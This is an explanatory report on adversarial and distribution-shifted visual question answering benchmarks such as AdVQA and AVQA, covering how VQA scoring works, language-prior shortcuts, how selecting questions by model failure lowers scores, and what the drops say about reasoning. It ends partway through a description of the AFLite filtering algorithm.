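# Adversarial and distribution-shifted test sets for visual question answering, and whether they reveal brittle reasoning

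## Visual question answering and the doubt about its high scores

In visual question answering (VQA), an artificial intelligence system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language and has to return an answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gives three examples of what the task can demand, all of which could be asked about a photograph of a pizza. Saying how many slices there are requires counting, identifying the kind of cheese requires noticing small differences, and judging whether the pizza is vegetarian requires some knowledge of food that isn't in the photograph.

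Researchers took up visual question answering partly because short answers are easy to mark and partly because answering well seems to require many abilities at once. By 2021 the best models scored almost as well as people on VQA v2, the standard test. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of models on AdVQA, a set of questions that people had written to fool one of them. Every model that scored above 70 out of 100 on VQA v2 scored below 30 on AdVQA. This fall may mean that the models never reasoned about the pictures, but several more ordinary explanations also fit the scores.

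### VQA v2 and how it scores an answer

For the first edition of the dataset, Agrawal and colleagues paid crowd workers to write questions about photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Three different workers each wrote one question per photograph. The instructions asked them to stump an imagined "smart robot" that could already name objects and recognise scenes and facial expressions. Ten other workers then answered each question. This edition has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, and about nine in ten of the answers are a single word. The second edition, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, again with ten answers each.

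The ten answers are there because people disagree. If n of the ten people gave a certain answer, a model that gives it earns

min(n/3, 1)

so three matching people are enough for full marks. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, take the case of a question about how someone is cutting vegetables. Four people wrote "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". By the formula "diced" earns 1, "cubed" earns 2/3 and "with knife" earns 1/3.

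The official script is slightly stricter. It leaves out each of the ten people in turn and averages the ten results. This makes model scores comparable with human scores, since a person's answer can only be compared with the other nine. For "cubed", eight of the ten rounds contain both matching people and give 2/3, while the other two contain only one and give 1/3, so the average is 0.6. An answer that matches three people scores 0.9, and a full score requires four.

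Before comparing answers, the script puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and drops articles, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*. After that the match has to be exact, so "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. This affects the human score, which was 83.30 on the first edition. Suppose five people write "happy" and the other five each pick a different synonym. A model that outputs "happy" gets full marks, while the ten people average only half. The human score therefore measures agreement in wording as well as correctness, and a model can exceed it by learning which word people use most often. Jolly and colleagues point out that a model cannot reach 100 either, because on some questions too few people gave the same answer.

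### What a model can learn without looking

A standard split divides a dataset at random into training and test sets, so any pattern in the training set appears in the test set at about the same rate. The first edition of the VQA dataset had strong patterns in its answers. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions starting "How many", and "tennis" to 41% of those starting "What sport is". A model that always answers "2" to "How many" questions will be right on about 39% of them in the test set without using the picture.

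Researchers call it a language prior when a model answers from the wording of the question alone. This is one kind of shortcut, a statistical pattern that often gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. The shortcut lacks grounding, which means basing the answer on the part of the image that the question is about.

Some of the patterns in the answers arose because the workers wrote their questions while looking at the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

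Models did pick up these habits. Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone, called a blind baseline, and it scored 50.39. Adding the picture raised the score to 57.75. People answering without the picture scored only 40.81, presumably because only the model had been trained on the dataset. On "how many" questions, a model with the picture scored 40.33, lower than the 43.78 scored by a model without it, while people scored 86.32.

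To make it harder to guess answers from the question alone, VQA v2 gave each question a second picture. Goyal and colleagues used an image-recognition network to find the 24 photographs in the collection most similar to the original. A worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different, and ten new people answered the question for that picture. If the correct answer is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, a model that sees only the question must get one of them wrong.

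In practice the pairing has gaps. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable picture among the 24, sometimes because the object was tiny and sometimes because exceptions are rare in the world, as with bananas that are not yellow. For another 9% or so, the new picture had the same answer as the old one. A blind model still scored 67.01 on the yes/no questions of VQA v2, where complete pairing would have kept the score near 50, apart from partial credit for minority answers.

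But the score of the 2016 VQA challenge's winning model fell from 60.36 to 54.22 when Goyal and colleagues trained it on the old questions and tested it on the paired ones. Training on the full paired set raised it to 59.14. The same change added less than two points to the blind model's score, so most of the recovery probably came from better use of the pictures rather than from learning new patterns in the wording. Another model, trained on the paired data, scored 54.57 overall but answered correctly for both pictures in only 17.7% of pairs. It gave the same answer for both pictures in about half of the pairs.

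Pairing also left the split unchanged, so training and test questions in VQA v2 still follow the same distribution. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) showed how much this helps a rule that reads only the opening words of a question and outputs the most common training answer for them. The rule scores 32.06 on VQA v2, compared with 35.13 on the first edition.

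### The scores in 2021

Well-known single models from 2020 and 2021 scored roughly 73 to 76 on VQA v2. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports the public leaderboard from late that year, on which people scored 80.83 and earlier systems between 74 and 80. The paper's own entry reached 81.26, using a vote among 46 models and separate modules for reading text and clocks. By 2023, the best result known to de Faria, Bastos and colleagues was 84.03 (*Visual Question Answering*).

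An overall score near the human one can hide a large weakness on one type of question. VinVL, one of the stronger systems on that leaderboard, matched people on "other" questions (67.87 against 67.97) and came within about three points of them on yes/no questions, but trailed by almost 19 points on number questions. This gap has little effect on the total because number questions make up only about an eighth of the dataset, while yes/no questions make up more than a third. Even the entry that overtook people overall was nine points behind them on number questions. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, had already complained that VQA scores were inflated and depended mostly on the easier questions.

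### Four ways to make a harder test

The word "adversarial" covers several quite different procedures, and they license different conclusions.

In the older and better-known sense, an adversarial example is a picture with noise added to its pixels that is too faint for a person to notice but changes the model's output, even though the question is the same. Robustness to such noise does not seem to carry over to hard questions. Sheng and colleagues found that VILLA, which was trained with statistically generated perturbations of a similar kind, did slightly worse on AdVQA than UNITER, a comparable model trained without them (25.79 against 26.94 for the large versions).

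People can also write the questions with a model in the loop. The annotator looks at an ordinary photograph, types a question, reads the model's answer and tries again until the model gets one wrong. AdVQA used this method, as did AVQA, a three-round dataset from the same year.

In adversarial filtering, an algorithm selects questions from an existing pool, so no one has to write new ones. It keeps the questions that a chosen model gets wrong, or those that shallow cues cannot solve. The questions themselves may be ordinary, because the method is adversarial only in how it selects them.

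Distribution shift is a difference between training and test data in the images, the questions, the answers or how they are combined. Researchers can create one without running a model. For example, VQA-CP re-divides the VQA questions so that the usual answers to a given kind of question differ between training and test, while the kind of photograph stays the same.

A distribution shift is a relation between two sets of data, so identifying one requires knowing both. This is easy for a model trained only on VQA v2, because one can count how often "2" was the answer to "how many" questions in training and compare that with the test set. Even a model first trained on other image collections usually learned its answer patterns from a known set of questions.

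*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes modern vision-language models as learning from millions or billions of image-text pairs scraped from the web, after which they can take on many tasks. If the developer does not disclose those data, outsiders cannot tell which answers were common in them or whether they include the test items. This is a problem for VQA-CP, because Agrawal and colleagues had to build its test set from questions whose answers were already public. A model trained on those questions faces no distribution shift on the test, so its score still measures how many questions it got right but is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar data.

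### From a lower score to a claim about reasoning

The argument from a fall in score to brittle reasoning rests on four premises.

1. The test items are valid, and people can answer them.
2. The method of choosing the items did not itself produce the fall.
3. The model earned its standard score by shortcuts that the new test blocks.
4. What the model lacks is reasoning, and not sight, reading or knowledge.

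Validity is the easiest of these to check. If people can't answer a question either, a model's failure on it doesn't reveal a weakness particular to models. People scored 91.18 on AdVQA, about ten points higher than on VQA v2, which suggests that the questions are valid. However, the metric rewards matching other people's answers, so the score may be higher simply because the new questions leave less room for synonyms.

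Selection is harder to rule out as a cause of the lower scores. If a test keeps only the questions a model got wrong, that model will score zero on it, even if it answered 99 of every 100 original questions correctly. Some of the drop on a test built from failures must therefore come from how the questions were selected, and we need to know how much before interpreting the rest.

The claim that models rely on shortcuts needs separate evidence, because one test can be harder than another without either involving shortcuts. A model may have used the picture properly to answer the old questions, then failed the new ones because they involve smaller objects or more text. Accuracy cannot distinguish this from reliance on shortcuts. In *GQA*, which introduced another VQA dataset, Hudson (2019) notes that accuracy alone does not reveal whether models ignore key words in the question or attend to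 irrelevant regions of the image, and therefore adds separate measures of grounding and consistency.

The last premise depends most on the word "reasoning", which often goes undefined. Sheng and colleagues attribute the low scores on AdVQA to a "reasoning gap", which they trace to several sources: models cannot read text or count, they rely heavily on patterns in VQA v2, they meet rare concepts and questions that need outside knowledge, and they combine image and language weakly. Much of that list is not reasoning in any ordinary sense. In one of their examples, three models correctly counted two cats in a photograph but got the brand of the television wrong, answering Sony, Samsung and Samsung when it was an LG. All three answers were television brands, so the mistake could have come from poor vision rather than a failure to understand the question.

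Reasoning here means combining several recognised facts by steps that also hold for new combinations of facts. For example, deciding whether there are enough slices of pizza for everyone at a table requires counting the slices, counting the people and comparing the two numbers. If a model counts seven slices where there are six and then compares correctly, the error is in its perception rather than its reasoning. If it has both counts right and still gives the wrong answer, the error is in its reasoning, at the comparison step. A model that outputs "yes" because such questions usually have that answer has not reasoned, even when it is right, and it will answer wrongly when there are more people than slices.

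Brittleness is different from a lack of reasoning. An ability is brittle if it works on familiar items but fails after a change that should make no difference to anyone who really has the ability, such as a black plate where the training pictures mostly had white ones. Sight can be brittle too, as in a model that recognises buses only from the side. A model that cannot compare two counts will fail both the standard test and the hard one, so it lacks the reasoning but is not brittle.

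## Questions written by people to fool a model

AdVQA and AVQA both appeared in June 2021. The two teams attacked different models, used different photographs and had different ways of checking a worker's claim that the model's answer was wrong, which makes their scores harder to compare.

### Collecting AdVQA

Sheng and colleagues chose MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge, as the model to attack. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The photographs came from COCO, like those in VQA v2, but the model had not trained on them. Before starting, workers read 11 examples of valid and invalid questions and had to pass a short quiz.

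Workers questioned the model about one photograph at a time until they had fooled it or made ten attempts. They could skip a photograph after the model had answered three questions correctly. They earned a bonus for each success that other people confirmed.

Two new workers then looked at the photograph, the question and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was wrong and whether the question was valid. A question is valid if a person needs the image to answer it and can answer it from the image. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because nobody needs a picture to answer it. "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the photograph shows several people doing different things. If the two workers disagreed, a third decided.

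Ten people answered each surviving question, as in VQA v2, and could also mark it unanswerable. To catch careless workers, the team mixed in questions with one obvious answer and barred anyone who failed this check three times.

Sheng and colleagues report 75,669 questions. Workers claimed to have fooled the model on 33,074 of them, and validators upheld 28,522 of these claims, so about one in seven failed the check. The upheld questions form a validation set of 5,123 and a test set of 23,399. Workers needed an average of 5.25 tries, with a median of four, and nearly four minutes for each validated success.

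At 5.25 tries each, 28,522 successes would require about 150,000 questions, twice the reported total. The total may count each worker's turn with a photograph once, however many questions the worker typed, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The model's reported error rate of 37.69% is the number of validated successes divided by this total. If the total counts turns, the rate is the share of turns that ended in a validated success, and the model answered a much larger share of individual questions correctly than the error rate suggests.

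### Collecting AVQA in three rounds

In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) had workers attack three models instead of one. The models were LXMERT and two sizes of UNITER, all pretrained on large collections of images and text before training on VQA. The software picked one of the three at random to answer each question, so workers had little chance to learn the quirks of a single model.

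Three workers saw each image, and each had up to five tries to fool the model. After each of the model's answers, the worker rated it "definitely correct", "definitely wrong" or "not sure". Only "definitely wrong" counted as a success, and the worker then had to supply the right answer. Nine other people then answered the question and rated their confidence. If more than three of them gave the same answer as the model, the team kept the question out of the test set. The team also dropped questions on which no two of the nine agreed.

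This check differs from the one for AdVQA, where validators saw the model's answer and judged it. A validator who sees a plausible answer may accept it without thinking of a better one, and answering from scratch avoids that influence. But independent answers can differ in wording even when people agree about the picture.

The first round used images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. Li and colleagues then added the new training questions to the training data, retrained all three models and ran a second round on fresh images from the same collection. They retrained the models again before the third round, which added film frames from the VCR dataset and user-posted images from the Fakeddit dataset.

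| Round | Questions collected | Claimed error rate | Verified error rate | Mean tries | Seconds per verified question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93,100 | 48.9% | 35.2% | 1.6 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 70,400 | 56.1% | 49.0% | 1.5 | 54.2 |
| 3 | 79,500 | 50.7% | 34.4% | 1.6 | 57.3 |
| All | 243,000 | 50.9% | 38.1% | 1.6 | 61.3 |

The counts here come from the paper's main table because its text gives different ones. For the first round, the text gives 38,700 verified and 28,200 unverified questions, while the table lists 93,100 questions, 45,600 of them verified. The text's two figures add up to the number of first-round questions in the final dataset, but the corresponding sum for the second round matches only the training portion. The text's figures therefore seem to cover only questions the team kept, though not consistently, while the table covers every question the workers wrote.

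The table's "verified" questions are those with ten answers, whether or not other people upheld the worker's claim to have fooled a model. There are 123,700 of them overall, or 50.9% of the total, which equals the number of successes that workers claimed. At the verified error rate of 38.1%, about 92,600 claims would have survived, so about a quarter failed, compared with a seventh for AdVQA. The validation and test sets, with 8,700 and 26,400 questions, contain only successful attacks, while the training set of 142,100 also includes questions that the models answered correctly.

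Retraining did not make the models noticeably harder to fool. The median number of tries stayed at one in every round, and workers needed less time in the second round than in the first. Li and colleagues suggest that the workers learned the models' weaknesses faster than the models learned from the new questions. The verified error rate did fall back in the third round, possibly because the film frames mostly show people, as many COCO photographs do. Consistent with this explanation, UNITER-Base trained only on the standard data scored 23.34 on questions about film frames and 19.59 on those about Fakeddit images.

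UNITER-Large, used in AVQA, scored 73.82 on VQA v2, and MoViE+MCAN, used in AdVQA, scored 73.56, so they were about equally strong on the standard test. The gap between AVQA's average of 1.6 tries and AdVQA's 5.25 therefore doesn't establish that AVQA's models were much weaker. AVQA's average includes unsuccessful sessions, and the five-try limit holds it down. Its images also came from outside COCO, whose photographs all of these models had trained on. Any of this could have lowered AVQA's average, but the two projects differed in too many ways for the number of tries to show which mattered most.

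### How far the scores fell

Most models in the table below were trained on VQA v2 and extra questions from Visual Genome, another public collection of annotated photographs. None were trained on the adversarial questions. In each pair, the first score is for VQA v2 and the second is for the new test set. The same model's VQA v2 scores differ slightly because each team trained its own version.

| Model | VQA v2 → AdVQA | VQA v2 → AVQA |
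|---|---|---|
| UNITER-Base | 71.87 → 25.16 | 72.70 → 18.81 |
| UNITER-Large | 73.57 → 26.94 | 73.82 → 20.55 |
| VILLA-Base | 70.94 → 25.14 | 73.37 → 19.68 |
| VILLA-Large | 72.29 → 25.79 | 74.58 → 20.42 |
| VisualBERT | 70.37 → 28.70 | |
| ViLBERT | 69.42 → 27.36 | |
| M4C | 67.66 → 33.52 | |
| LXMERT | | 72.31 → 19.31 |
| BUTD | | 67.60 → 19.71 |
| ClipBERT | | 69.08 → 21.16 |

Every model scores much lower on the new sets, and the differences between models almost disappear. The seven models that Li and colleagues tested span seven points on VQA v2 but less than two and a half on AVQA. A lead of a few points on VQA v2 did not predict a higher score on either new set. BUTD, which predates large-scale pretraining on images and text, trails UNITER-Base by five points on VQA v2 but scores slightly higher on AVQA. M4C, which can read text in photographs, has the best AdVQA score in the table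 but the lowest VQA v2 score of the seven models listed for AdVQA.

MoViE+MCAN, the model that the AdVQA workers attacked, scored 10.33, while a freshly trained copy scored 26.64. The attacked model scored above zero because it earned partial credit when some of the ten people who answered a question gave the same wrong or debatable answer. On questions where all ten agreed, its accuracy was about 0.1%.

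Unfamiliar photographs cannot be the main reason for the drops in accuracy. AdVQA uses COCO photographs like those the models trained on, but UNITER-Base lost almost 47 points on it, compared with 54 on AVQA.

Sheng and colleagues also tested some ready-made models whose training photographs overlapped with those in the AdVQA validation set. VinVL-Large had the highest AdVQA score, 37.12, and scored 76.23 on VQA v2. OSCAR-Large scored 92.64 on VQA v2, well above the human score, probably because its training data included many of the same questions. It scored 31.60 on AdVQA, so training on a photograph evidently helped little with new and difficult questions about it.

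The models in the table also choose their answers from a fixed list of common VQA v2 answers, so they lose points when the right answer isn't on it, however well they understand the picture. One AdVQA question asks what three letters in a photograph spell. All ten people answered "pub", which was not on the list. The list covers the answers to 77.2% of the AdVQA validation questions. For AVQA, Li and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked the best answer on the list would score 79.28, while one free to use any words could reach 93.21. The fixed list therefore lowers scores somewhat, but the best possible score with it is still about 60 points above the actual ones.

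### Whether people can answer the questions

Li and colleagues report a human score for AVQA in an appendix, separate from their model results. They picked one of the ten answers to each question at random, scored it against the other nine, and repeated this ten times. The average was 78.15 on the AVQA test set, less than three points below the 80.78 that Sheng and colleagues report for people on VQA v2.

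People agreed with one another slightly more in each round, scoring 75.14, 78.83 and 81.15. The team's filter raised these scores a little by removing questions on which people were unsure and no two answers matched. Even so, the questions were roughly as answerable as ordinary ones. People scored a few points lower on AVQA than on VQA v2, while UNITER-Base scored 54 points lower.

People scored 91.18 on the AdVQA test set, much higher than on VQA v2. The gap was smaller on the validation sets, where they scored 87.53 on AdVQA and 84.73 on VQA v2. One possible reason for the larger test gap is that number questions make up 42% of AdVQA's test set but only 32% of its validation set, and numbers have no synonyms. Sheng and colleagues suggest that workers also wrote more specific questions, because they had to decide clearly whether the model had failed.

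People can still disagree on number questions. When asked how many people were in a room, five of the ten annotators answered "6", three answered "7", one answered "5" and one answered "8". Under the usual formula, a model that outputs "7" gets full marks, even though "6" was the most common answer. Disagreement seems less common in AdVQA than in VQA v2. At least three annotators agreed on an answer for 97.7% of AdVQA validation questions, against 93.4% for VQA v2.

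Two details of the procedure may have widened the gap between people and models on AdVQA. First, both the people who wrote the questions and those who answered them could zoom in with a digital magnifier. Second, people could answer "unanswerable", which was not on any model's answer list. It was the most common answer to questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no, and always giving it would score 9.29 on them. These questions make up 40% of the test set, so this amounts to less than four points overall. But a question that many people call unanswerable should arguably not be in the test at all.

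Neither detail comes close to explaining a gap of more than 60 points. People can answer the questions in both datasets, so the first premise of the argument from low scores to brittle reasoning holds. However, the human score for AVQA comes from the people who supplied the reference answers, and someone new to the task might do somewhat worse.

### Automatic attacks on the wording

Paying people to write questions is slow, and researchers who study text-only models often generate adversarial questions automatically. Li and colleagues tried three such methods on existing questions about 5,000 COCO images. Each method rewords a question and tests the new versions on the model until the answer changes or it runs out of variations. Sears rewords the whole question by translating it into another language and back. Textfooler replaces individual words with synonyms, while Sememe+PSO replaces them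 with words that have the same labels for basic units of meaning.

Sears succeeded on 11.6% of questions and reduced the model's accuracy from 69.1 to 63.0. Textfooler succeeded on only 1.4%, after an average of 39.5 tries. Sememe+PSO attacks only questions of more than ten words, which excluded 94.8% of the questions. It succeeded on 88.6% of the rest, but that is less than 5% of all the questions, whereas people had a success rate of 38.1%.

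Even these rates are probably too high, because they count every changed answer as a mistake. The methods depend on the right answer staying the same after rewording, and Li and colleagues found that it often doesn't when the question is about a picture. In one of their examples, a method replaces "window" with "skylights", which might be interchangeable in a text about houses. But if a photograph shows a room with four windows and no skylights, a model that answers "4" when asked how many windows there are and "0" when asked how many skylights there are is right both times, and the change is still counted as a successful attack.

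A program that checks whether two questions mean roughly the same thing cannot catch such errors from the text alone. It has no information about which objects are in the photograph, so it cannot tell whether the new word refers to the same ones. Someone has to look at the image and answer the new question, which brings back most of the human labour that the automatic method was supposed to save.

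The comparison between people and programs still somewhat favours people. An automatic attack has to start from an existing question and keep its meaning, while a worker can abandon a question about the colour of a bus and ask about the small print on its side. The number of tries is also a poor measure of effort, since 40 tries require little computation. A successful rewording, if it keeps the meaning, would also be better evidence of brittleness than a new question, because the model got the original question right. A new question that fools the model may have been hard for it in any wording.

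### Later models on AdVQA

Several groups have since used AdVQA to test newer models, though not always in a way that yields a simple accuracy. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) studies models that may decline to answer when unsure. One of its tests mixes 90% VQA v2 questions with 10% AdVQA questions. OFA-Large, then one of the best models on VQA v2, scored 77.79 on VQA v2 alone and 74.79 on the mixture. If x is its score on the AdVQA questions, then

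0.9 × 77.79 + 0.1 × x = 74.79

which makes x about 48. The estimate could easily be off by a point or two, because any small error in the other scores grows tenfold in the calculation. The same calculation gives about 43 for the smaller OFA-Base and 35 for CLIP-ViL.

The paper also shows that the models were often confident when they were wrong. If OFA-Large answers only the questions it is most confident about, with an error rate limit of 1%, it can answer 16.31% of the questions on VQA v2. When a tenth of the questions come from AdVQA, it can answer only 1.30%. A separate component that learned to predict mistakes raised the second figure to 25.38%, so the model's internal signals contained some information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

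*Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) found the same problem in BLIP, another model trained on over 100 million image-text pairs and then on VQA v2. To keep its error rate on AdVQA to 20%, BLIP would have had to decline about 99% of the questions. On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, it could have answered a quarter of them at the same error rate. When BLIP answered nearly every AdVQA question, 56% of its answers were wrong.

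*FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) reports more direct scores for PaliGemma-3B, a vision-language model from Google with about three billion parameters, using the formula min(n/3, 1) described earlier. Without further training, PaliGemma scored 54.42 on VQA v2 and 30.46 on AdVQA. After training on VQA v2, it scored 86.29 and 49.82. In *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025), the same group raised the AdVQA score to 51.41 with a training method that limits how far the model drifts from its original state.

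Training on ordinary VQA v2 questions raised PaliGemma's AdVQA score by 20 points, but part of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format. LLaVA-7B, a conversational model, scored 3.27 on VQA v2 before further training and 72.49 after training on a tenth of the data. So little training is unlikely to have taught it to interpret images. It had probably been answering in full sentences, which get no credit under exact matching. A low AdVQA score from a model without this training could therefore mean that it cannot answer the questions or only that it answers in the wrong format.

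The VQA v2 scores in this experiment also look suspiciously high. PaliGemma's 86.29 is above the best result that de Faria and colleagues knew of in 2023. When the team updated all of the model's parameters on only a tenth of the training data, its score rose to 95.80. At least three people agreed on the answer to only 93.4% of VQA v2 questions, so 95.80 is close to the highest possible score. The questions or their answers may have been in PaliGemma's original training data. If so, the drop from 86.29 to 49.82 exaggerates how much harder AdVQA is for the model, although the 49.82 may still be valid.

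The AdVQA scores since 2021 aren't strictly comparable either. The original paper had 5,123 validation questions and 23,399 test questions, but Huang and colleagues used 10,000. *Consistency and Uncertainty* also used about 10,000 and describes them as the official validation set, so the public validation set may have grown after the original paper appeared. Reported scores rose from between 25 and 37 in 2021 to about 50 in 2025, still some 35 to 40 points below human scores.

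PaliGemma-3B was a small model even in 2025, so its score does not measure what the largest vision-language models can do. Huang and colleagues did not include AVQA in their ten datasets, so they report no comparable AVQA score.

Both teams intended to keep expanding their datasets, replacing each model that workers had fooled with a stronger one. PaliGemma, however, was tested on AdVQA questions that workers had written to fool MoViE+MCAN. Its score of about 50 measures how well it answers questions that fooled another model, but doesn't measure how many tries a worker would need to fool PaliGemma itself.

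## What choosing questions by model failure does to the score

AdVQA and AVQA contain only questions that some model had already answered wrongly, which accounts for part of the fall in model scores. People can answer most of these questions, so broken questions don't explain the low scores.

### Two models and 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 730 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly, roughly the rate of a strong model on VQA v2 in 2020. If someone then makes a harder test by keeping only the 270 questions it got wrong, the model scores 0%, although it has not changed and nobody has written a new question.

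B's score depends on how many of A's errors it shares. If the errors are independent, B still gets 73% of the 270 right, or about 197. If B fails on exactly the same questions as A, it scores 0% as well. With k errors in common, its score is

(270 − k) / 270

Real models fall somewhere in between, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose every model has a 96% chance of answering each of 500 easy questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of 500 hard ones. Each model can still expect 480 + 250 = 730 correct answers. A will miss about 20 easy questions and 250 hard ones. B gets about 19 of those easy questions and 125 of the hard ones right, or 53%. Its score drops 20 points because hard questions now make up 93% of the test instead of half.

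Selection can therefore lower the scores of models that weren't used to choose the questions. Such a drop is evidence that models tend to fail on the same questions, but it doesn't mean that B is worse than its original score suggested.

### The retrained copy of the attacked model

AdVQA's questions were chosen because MoViE+MCAN answered them wrongly. It scored 10.33 on AdVQA, while a copy that Sheng and colleagues trained with a different random seed scored 26.64. Most other models scored 25 to 29, so the copy's result was typical. The copy scored two points lower than the original on VQA v2, so its 16-point lead on AdVQA doesn't come from being a better model.

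One of the two explanations Sheng and colleagues offer for the gap is that the workers overfitted to the model they were questioning and found weaknesses that its copy lacks. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe how this happens in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They attacked a model that answers questions about a text, noticed that it tended to give short answers, and began asking for things like the "full location" of a television plot.

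The other explanation is how Sheng and colleagues chose checkpoints, which are states of a model saved at different points in its training. For each model they tested, they kept the checkpoint that scored best on the AdVQA validation questions. They couldn't do this for the attacked model because it had to exist before the questions did. Choosing checkpoints this way probably helped the other models a little, but it is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. When they went further and trained VisualBERT and ViLBERT on the validation questions, the models' test scores rose by only 4.4 and 5.5 points.

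Choosing questions that the original model got wrong would produce a gap between its score and the copy's even if the workers had found no weakness specific to it. Whenever the original made a chance error that the copy would have avoided, the question went into the test and lowered only the original's score.

Because all the models scored low, Sheng and colleagues conclude that the questions mostly reflect shortcomings of VQA techniques in general. The copy's score partly supports this. If the workers had mainly found quirks of one trained model, the copy should have scored much closer to 70. Most of the failures were therefore common to the models of the time. But those models had trained on largely the same questions and chose from similar lists of answers, so the cause may lie in the training data as much as in the techniques.

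Scores in this range are also hard to distinguish from guessing. A rule that always answers "no" to yes/no questions, "2" to number questions and "unanswerable" to everything else scores 27.39 on AdVQA. Choosing questions by model failure may have raised that score. On yes/no questions alone, always answering "no" scores 62.28, compared with 52.74 for the retrained copy. If the attacked model tended to answer "yes", most of its errors would be on questions whose answer is "no", and other models with the same tendency would fail on them too.

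### An estimate of the score before selection

The published collection counts allow a rough estimate, which Sheng and colleagues do not report themselves, of how the attacked model did before its successes were discarded. Of the 75,669 questions collected, workers claimed to have fooled the model on 43.71%, and validators upheld the claim for 37.69%. That leaves 56% of the questions on which the model was not shown to be wrong if every claim is accepted, or 62% if only the validated claims are.

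| Questions | Attacked model | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 73.56 | 71.36 |
| All questions written for AdVQA | about 56 to 62 (estimate) | not reported |
| AdVQA test set | 10.33 | 26.64 |

By this estimate, using questions written to fool the model lowered its score by 11 to 17 points, and discarding the ones that didn't fool it lowered the score by another 46 to 52 points.

The estimate has several weaknesses, and the most serious is the total number of questions it uses. As the previous section noted, an average of 5.25 tries per success implies about 150,000 questions. If so, the model was not shown to be wrong on 78% to 81% of them. That is higher than its VQA v2 score, so there would be no drop in its score before questions were selected by model failure.

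Invalid questions also make the figures harder to interpret. Validators could reject a worker's claim that the model had failed either because the model was right or because the question was bad, and nobody checked the questions for which workers made no such claim. Workers stopped writing questions about a photograph once they had fooled the model, so photographs on which it did well received more questions.

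The scoring also differs, because a worker judged each answer right or wrong, while the VQA formula gives partial credit when only a few of ten people gave the same answer. An answer that a worker accepted as reasonable might score zero if none of the ten gave it.

Finally, workers get better at fooling the model with feedback, so the error rate depends on their experience as well as on the model. When Romero Diaz and colleagues worked individually, their share of successful attacks rose over four sessions, from 0 to 0.44, then 0.50, then 0.61. These sessions covered only 49 questions, and sessions with two annotators had no clear trend.

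AVQA's counts are less ambiguous because its total covers every question the workers wrote. By the same arithmetic, the three attacked models were not shown to be wrong on 49% to 62% of those questions, compared with scores of 72 to 74 on VQA v2 and about 20 on the final test set. The workers' questions again seem to have been harder than ordinary ones, but most of the drop in score comes from selecting questions by model failure.

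An error rate over all the questions avoids much of this problem, since no model is bound to fail on every one. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the online platform that Sheng and colleagues used, and reports validated error rates of 33% to 44% for its first four tasks, all text-based. Sheng and colleagues compare their error rate of 37.69% with 9.52% for ANLI, a text dataset that workers wrote to make a series of models fail, and infer that VQA models are much easier to fool. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing error rates across tasks, because the interfaces and the attacked models differ.

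The natural check for models that the workers did not attack would be to score them on the discarded questions too, but Sheng and colleagues do not report those scores.

### Whether the test still covers the ability

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building tests from examples that current models get wrong, which they argue is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They discuss text benchmarks, and their criticism covers both algorithmic filtering and questions that people write to make a model fail.

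Their main concern is coverage, because any part of the task that the attacked model has already mastered disappears from the test. Suppose that MoViE+MCAN almost always named the colour of a bus correctly. AdVQA would then contain hardly any questions about bus colours, and a later model that mistook red buses for green ones would lose almost no points.

Such a test also rewards a model for making different errors from the attacked model, rather than fewer errors. In the example above, suppose B shares 200 of A's 270 errors and so scores 26%. Model C answers only 500 of the original 1,000 questions correctly, but these include 200 of the 270 that A got wrong. C scores 74% and ranks first, although it is by far the least accurate of the three on the original questions. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could aim for this result, for instance by avoiding the attacked model's pretraining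 data so that the new model makes different mistakes.

The mix of question types in AdVQA explains little of the low scores. AdVQA has many more number questions than VQA v2, and only 18% of its questions are yes/no, but weighting the retrained copy's results on the three question types by their VQA v2 proportions raises the copy's total by only about two points. These figures would not show narrower gaps in coverage, such as missing questions about colour.

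Lost coverage matters more for interpreting a high score than a low one. A future model could score 90 on AdVQA and still lack abilities that MoViE+MCAN had in 2020, because the test leaves out questions that MoViE+MCAN answered correctly. A low score still shows that a model fails on valid questions.

Bowman and Dahl suggest keeping an ordinary benchmark for regular use and adding occasional adversarial competitions, in which people would attack several systems and the organisers would compare how hard it was to find valid failures for each. Each system would then be tested on questions written against it rather than on questions chosen because another system failed them.

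### Filtering by algorithm

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is a program that selects hard items from an existing dataset. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of commonsense problems in text. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then analysed it and applied it to other datasets.

1. Train a large model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. For *WinoGrande*, this took 6,000 of 53,000 items.
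2. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, called its features.
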